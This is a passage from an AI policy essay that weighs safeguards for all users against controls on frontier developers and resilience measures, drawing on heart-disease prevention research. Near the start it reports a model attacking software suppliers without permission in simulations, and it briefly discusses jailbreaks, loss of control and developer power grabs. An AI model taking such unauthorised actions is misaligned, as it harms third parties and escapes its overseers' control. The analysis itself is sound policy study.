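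Developers already assess loss of control separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misaligned models, whose aims differ from what their developers intended, as a threat distinct from weapons. It also judges that customers' use is less likely to lead to a misalignment catastrophe than use inside the company. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during hacking tests. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Screening users wouldn't have prevented those attacks, because no user had asked for them.

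A developer's seizure of power differs even more from user misuse, because the company's leaders would control the safeguards. For both loss of control and a seizure of power, the high-risk group is the few developers with the most capable models, and they may account for a large share of the expected deaths. If only a tenth of the expected deaths in the slow-progress forecast came from these two kinds of catastrophe, that would still be about 14,000 a year, more than the hypothetical toll from everyday harm.

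## What each approach prevents and what it costs

Whether governments should put most of their effort into controlling a few AI developers depends partly on how much harm each measure would prevent and how much it would burden the people it affects, most of whom were never going to hurt anybody. This is true even if those developers account for most of the expected deaths from AI. Medical researchers have debated the same question about heart disease for decades, with far better data, and still disagree.

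### When it is worth treating everyone

In *The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies*, Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008) estimated how many heart attacks and similar events each of four strategies would prevent over five years. They simulated more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease.

| Strategy | Events prevented |
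| --- | --- |
| A mild measure for everyone, such as a public health campaign | 0.75 million |
| Treating the 25% with the highest LDL ("bad") cholesterol | 0.79 million |
| Treating the 25% with the highest overall risk | 1.56 million |
| A moderately strong treatment for everyone | 1.87 million |

Treating everyone prevented the most events, as Rose would have expected. But it meant treating 62 people for each event prevented, compared with 19 when doctors chose patients by overall risk. That works out to about 116 million people treated under the population strategy and about 30 million under the targeted one. The additional 86 million people treated under the population strategy account for only 310,000 of the events prevented, or about one for every 280 of them. If the treatment harmed more than one in 280 of them as badly as a heart attack would, treating them would do more harm than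 good.

Zulman and colleagues found that even slight side effects gave targeting a large advantage. Less accurate predictions reduced that advantage only a little. They concluded that a population strategy can be an excellent choice, provided it has almost no adverse effects.

A later simulation, *Strategies for Primary Prevention of Coronary Heart Disease*, had the opposite result. Giving everyone high doses of statins, which lower cholesterol, was the cheapest and most effective strategy. It prevented about 7.3 million heart attacks, though it caused about a million cases of hepatitis and more than half a million of muscle disease. A long list of side effects is therefore not enough to rule out a population strategy, because their severity and the size of the benefit also matter.

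### How far everyone's risk can fall

The choice also depends on how much a population strategy can realistically achieve. *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel, Lim and colleagues, 2006) used a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults to estimate how many deaths from coronary heart disease different strategies would prevent over ten years. Lowering everyone's cholesterol by 2% would prevent 5,160 deaths. Giving statins to the 11.1% of people with high cholesterol would prevent 15,500, and giving them to the 12.9% with the highest overall risk would prevent 35,800. Two thirds of that last group didn't have high cholesterol, so screening for cholesterol alone would miss them.

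Two years earlier, *Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies* (Emberson and colleagues, 2004) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about middle-aged British men. Treating the 6% at highest risk with four kinds of drug would have cut major cardiovascular disease by at most 11%, and treating the top 26% would have cut it by 34%. Lowering every man's cholesterol and blood pressure by 10% could have cut it by 45%.

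Much of the disagreement is about assumptions. Manuel and colleagues thought a 10% reduction in cholesterol was optimistic, because it had fallen by only about 2% over ten years in a study of 21 countries. They also objected that Emberson and colleagues had left out people who already had heart disease, who accounted for 35% of the predicted deaths in Canada. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* summarises the reply from other researchers, who said that cholesterol had fallen by 10–18% in some places and that including people who were already ill had inflated the benefits of the high-risk strategy. They also said the analysis ignored patients who don't take their tablets, although Manuel and colleagues had reported that the advantage of targeting would disappear if only 16% of patients took theirs.

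The Canadian figures can support either strategy. If cholesterol falls by 2% and patients always take their statins, the high-risk strategy saves about seven times as many lives as the population strategy. But if cholesterol falls by 10% and the benefit rises in proportion, the population strategy saves about 26,000 lives, which is more than the roughly 18,000 the high-risk strategy saves if only half of its patients take their statins.

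Both strategies seem to have worked. *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality* (Ahmadi and Lanphear, 2022) combined 22 studies of the decline in heart disease deaths in rich countries, and attributed 48% of the decline to lower risk factors across the population and 42% to medical care. The share attributed to the population strategy ranged from 19% to 73% across the individual studies.

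Someone planning safeguards for AI has to make similar assumptions with much less evidence. A criminal can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, just as a patient can stop taking the tablets. *The High-benefit Approach* points out that treatment doesn't always help the people at highest risk. This problem is probably worse with AI, because refusals deter casual offenders more than dangerous ones.

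### Blocking misuse without blocking use

The most obvious side effect of an AI safeguard is that the model refuses legitimate requests. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, turn their "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" into a formula with two parts. The first compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

value ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) / (number of legitimate uses × average value)

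The second compares how strongly a safeguard affects each of them:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught × effect on each) / (share of legitimate uses caught × effect on each)

Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If the result is above 1, the safeguard does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it. (The paper's verbal definition of the second ratio is upside down, but its formula is the right way up.)

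Suppose people send an image generator a million requests, and 1,000 of them are for sexual pictures of real people who haven't consented. A filter catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 900 misuses and 9,990 legitimate requests, or about 11 legitimate requests per misuse. Few people would say that a fake nude does less harm than 11 unnecessary refusals. If half of the 900 blocked pictures are then made with another tool, the filter refuses about 22 legitimate requests for each picture it prevents, and it still looks worthwhile.

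The trade-off is much worse for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Anderljung and Hazell note that a phishing email can look just like a marketing email. They mention an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, which caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If one request in 10,000 were for phishing, a filter with the same error rates would block about 3,500 legitimate requests for each phishing email it stopped. Better filters exist now, but no filter can tell a phishing email from a marketing email if nothing in the text differs. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating users who keep making them, which disrupts other users less than refusing their requests.

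Filters that block help with weapons are more accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that new filters reduced the success rate of simulated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, though this difference could be due to chance. On a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 380,000 extra refusals a day. Taken at face value, these filters prevent about 95% of the harm from this kind of misuse and lose about 0.4% of the value of ordinary use. They would be worthwhile if the expected harm without them were more than about 1/250 of the value of ordinary use. The 95% is probably too high for a real attacker, who can keep trying or use another model. The 0.4% may also be too high, since people can rephrase a refused question.

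Anderljung and Hazell don't think restricting what models can do should be the usual answer. Restrictions come early, when nobody knows yet what the user will do with the result, so they tend to be blunt. Police mostly investigate crimes after they happen, for similar reasons. But three things strengthen the case for a restriction:

- Later measures wouldn't be enough.
- The possible harm is very large.
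- The restriction would barely affect legitimate use.

Anderljung and Hazell use the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system. Two researchers reversed its preference for harmless molecules by swapping a 1 and a 0 in the program. Within hours, an old laptop had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. It would be very hard to protect everybody from a chemical attack once someone had the weapon. They suggest keeping such systems on the developer's computers, blocking results above a certain toxicity, and letting approved researchers apply for access. Drug companies would lose very little under these restrictions.

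Some safeguards increase legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies hadn't invested in stopping it. Spam filters sometimes lose a genuine message, but hardly anyone would want to use email without them.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

Banning an app that exists only to undress people in photographs blocks almost no legitimate use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added such a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

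The ban also covers some general products. The legal text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The ban therefore in effect requires providers of general image generators to protect everyone whose photograph a user might upload.

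This could matter more than closing the specialised sites. At the rates Bloomberg reported in January 2026, nine leading nudification sites would together make about a tenth as many sexualised images as Grok did. But many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, and the ban covers intimate parts and explicit acts. Jarovsky also quotes an exception for changes that don't expose more of the intimate parts. So some of the pictures that caused the January scandal may still be legal under this rule.

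The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge a law, but this one may work poorly against small sites. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, and would pay only if the authorities could find its owners and enforce the fine.

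The ban also leaves out most of the people who make the pictures. It covers people who use a system for this purpose only if they are "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph would be subject only to other laws, if any apply. Someone who already has an open-weight image model at home can keep using it.

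### Crisis replies, age checks and labels

A better reply to someone in crisis comes close to meeting what Zulman and colleagues required of a population strategy. If a chatbot wrongly decides that a novelist is suicidal and gives the number of a crisis line, the novelist loses a few seconds. Developers can therefore accept many false alarms, although these do more harm if the company ends the conversation or calls the police. Bad replies became much rarer in OpenAI's tests during 2025, but nobody has shown how many lives the improvement saved.

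Age checks have a clearer target, since most of the well-known suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers. Restricting what a chatbot does with teenagers is a high-risk strategy, but it requires a company to check everyone's age. If one user in ten is under 18, nine adults have to prove their age for each teenager the check protects. Asking for identity documents may be a serious intrusion on adults who use a chatbot to discuss their health or their marriage. Guessing age from behaviour seems less intrusive, but the company will treat some adults as children and miss some children. A teenager can also borrow a parent's account.

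Labels on AI-made content leave users free to make what they like. A second EU rule, Jarovsky explains, requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks to their output. Older systems have a grace period until 2 December, but those that entered the market from August 2026 onwards don't. Anderljung and Hazell favour such marks because the marks make later measures work better. For example, a social network can label or remove a marked picture, and the police may be able to trace it. But someone can remove the mark from a text by having another system paraphrase it.

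How much a label helps depends on whether the harm comes from deception. A voter who learns that a video is fake can disregard it. A label is little comfort to a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her, because the humiliation doesn't depend on their believing it's real. It would help her mainly if it led the platform to remove the picture before her colleagues saw it.

### What the law requires of frontier developers

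Laws aimed at frontier developers deal mostly with larger disasters. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report.

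Under the California law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides, or a scam that took $1,000 from each of a thousand people, would not meet that definition. This makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but complying with it doesn't show how safe a product is for ordinary users. The two states mostly ask developers to disclose what they do. Disclosure puts little burden on developers and helps outsiders notice a careless company, but it prevents harm only if somebody acts on the information.

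In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something stricter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements for a law on frontier AI, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in more detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
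2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for risks in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much stronger model might have to wait before it could help to build the next one.
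5. Some further rule would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

Existing duties take effect mostly at release, whereas this proposal also covers what happens inside the company. Embedded evaluators might notice an employee who misuses an unreleased model, or a model that causes harm during testing. They might also notice a chief executive's attempt to seize power, although a company planning that would have a strong reason to hide it from the evaluators. The proposal would do little about fake nudes or bad medical advice.

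Amodei argues that voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that defects could endanger the public. Anthropic has nevertheless adopted some. Stanton reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future ones. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. A short wait is a small burden for a company, but it protects people only if someone uses the 14 days to look for problems and is willing to act on them.

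Amodei opposes a pause, arguing that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states might get ahead, and that AI has great benefits. Anthropic would presumably lose money from a pause and gain from rules that bind its competitors. This is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 and not yet law, would prohibit AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the ban would give up the whole value of the models it forbids. If Amodei is right about medicine and science, that value could be enormous. The ban could still be worth it if there is even a moderate chance that such a system would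 kill a large part of humanity, provided that other countries didn't build the system anyway. It would not undo harm from the models people already have.

### Stopping the spread of dangerous abilities

Controls on a few developers work against misuse only while no one else has dangerous models. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping such models from terrorists and other malicious actors. They call this nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons. It involves tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models, and building in safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks.

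The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, disagrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could help someone attack a power grid or release a virus, that some people would try, and that one success could be catastrophic. The dispute is about whether anyone can keep the ability from spreading for long.

Toner distinguishes the most advanced models at any given time from models with a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can do it, and a government can watch them. But once a model can do something, the cost of building another that can do the same falls quickly. A task that required a huge computing centre can often be done on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Someone who wants to make a known virus needs only a model good enough for that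 task, not the best in the world.

Toner asks us to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on a fixed AI ability would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year.

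The figures on open-weight models support Toner's side. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and the gap is still a matter of months. That average covers many tests and may not apply to weapons-related abilities, particularly if developers remove dangerous material from the training data. Unless the lag for dangerous abilities is much longer, a government that tightly controls a few closed models will gain months of protection rather than decades.

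Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Suppose preparing for a new kind of attack takes three years, and open-weight models become able to carry it out six months after the best closed model does. If defenders start preparing when the closed model gains the ability, society is exposed for two and a half years. If they forecast the ability a year ahead and start then, the exposure falls to a year and a half. If developers also delay open release by a year, it falls to six months.

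Toner supports both of those steps, including limited efforts to delay the spread. So the two sides are closer than their labels suggest, at least for the next few years. They differ over whether delay is the main aim or a way to gain time. Toner also thinks many supporters of nonproliferation worry more about losing control of AI than about terrorists, and would be satisfied with a delay of a year or two.

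The best argument against relying on resilience is that preparation may take too long. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but stockpiling protective equipment or developing a vaccine that works against every kind of flu could take years. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if several new threats arrive together. In that case, a few extra months could help a good deal, even if getting them meant giving up some openness.

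Toner says the argument also doesn't apply to loss of control. That danger may come first from the most advanced models, which only a few companies can train, and society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. Toner thinks export controls on chips make more sense against this danger than against someone with eight chips in a basement. Amodei also wants export controls, and he wants to block China's remote use of data centres and act against distillation (training a model on another model's answers). These measures could lengthen the lag somewhat, but an open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

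### Protecting everyone from rare attacks

The choice between safeguards for all users and controls on a few developers tends to leave out resilience measures, which are population strategies against rare catastrophes. The population is everyone who could become a victim, rather than everyone who uses AI. Even if only a handful of people could start an epidemic, resilience measures can make one harder to start and easier to stop without anyone having to identify those people.

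Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy pieces of DNA. Suppliers that screen both the customer and the order can stop an attacker who used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Anderljung and Hazell similarly think that, for toxins, controls on chemicals and their manufacturers probably matter even more than controls on AI.

The best evidence on the size of the effect is the experts' forecast that DNA screening and jailbreak-resistant models would together remove about two thirds of the epidemic risk in a world where AI helps non-experts make influenza. Because the experts considered both measures at once, we can't tell how much screening contributes. Screening would probably contribute more as open-weight models improve, since safeguards on closed models would then stop fewer people.

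Screening also seems to burden legitimate users less than safeguards on chatbots do. Far fewer people order DNA than use AI, and a laboratory can usually wait a day while a supplier checks an unusual order. But screening has the same weakness as a jailbreak-proof model, because an attacker can look for the least careful supplier. A voluntary scheme could therefore cover most orders and still miss most of the dangerous ones. A legal requirement for every supplier, preferably in many countries, would prevent much more harm than the increase in coverage suggests.

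Software patches protect people in a similar way. When a company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the patch is safe from anyone who would have exploited that flaw, whether a government or a teenager. Suppose criminals learn to exploit the flaw after 30 days. If the number of unpatched customers halves every 30 days, half of all customers are still exposed when the attacks begin. If it halves every 10 days, only one in eight is exposed.

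AI can help criminals exploit the flaw sooner or help customers patch it sooner. If it lets criminals exploit the flaw after 10 days and customers patch no faster than before, 79% of customers are exposed. Customers would have to patch three times as fast to keep that figure at half. Toner therefore recommends building the hacking abilities of the best models into defensive software before similar models are widely available, and helping the operators of critical infrastructure change their practices. Hospitals and power companies may be the slowest to patch because they can't easily switch off their machines, and a successful attack on them could kill people.

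The remaining measures on Toner's list would work after an outbreak had begun. They include faster detection of disease, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that manufacturers can produce quickly. Toner isn't a biosecurity specialist and offers them only as a sketch. Stopping a slightly larger share of outbreaks each week can prevent most of the extreme ones, so these measures could be valuable even if they never completely stop an attack. They would also help against natural epidemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted if the fears about AI proved exaggerated.

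The prevention paradox, in Rose's sense, applies to all of this. Nearly everyone whose taxes pay for a stockpile will get nothing from it in a typical year. The same is true of salt targets, but those at least measurably lower blood pressure. A stockpile for an epidemic that doesn't happen looks like waste, which may be why governments find it easy to cut.

### Which approach suits which harm

These are rough judgements, based on who causes each harm, how easily they can switch models, and what the measures cost.

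| Harm | Safeguards for all users | Controls on frontier developers | Resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad advice and harm to people in crisis | Most useful, because few users try to avoid them | Useful only if the rules cover everyday products | Crisis services and doctors can help |
| Fake intimate images | Good against casual users, poor against people with open-weight tools | Little use, since smaller companies' tools are good enough | Platforms can remove pictures, often too late |
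| Organised fraud | Limited, because scam messages look ordinary | Little use, since scammers don't need the best models | Banks and police can act whichever model the criminals use |
| Covert propaganda | Limited | Little use, unless the developer itself slants the model | Platforms can remove fake accounts, and labels help with deception |
| Hacking | Slows some attackers, who may divide up the work or switch models | Gains some months before the strongest tools spread | Fast patching protects everyone who installs it |
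| Engineered epidemics | Useful while open-weight models are less capable | Gains time and protects against theft | DNA screening and a quick response work whichever model an attacker uses |
| Misuse of unreleased models by staff | Almost no use | Most useful, particularly access controls and outside evaluators | Helps against some of the results |
| Loss of control, or a developer's seizure of power | Almost no use | Most useful, if the rules cover internal models | Doubtful, because nobody has experience of it |
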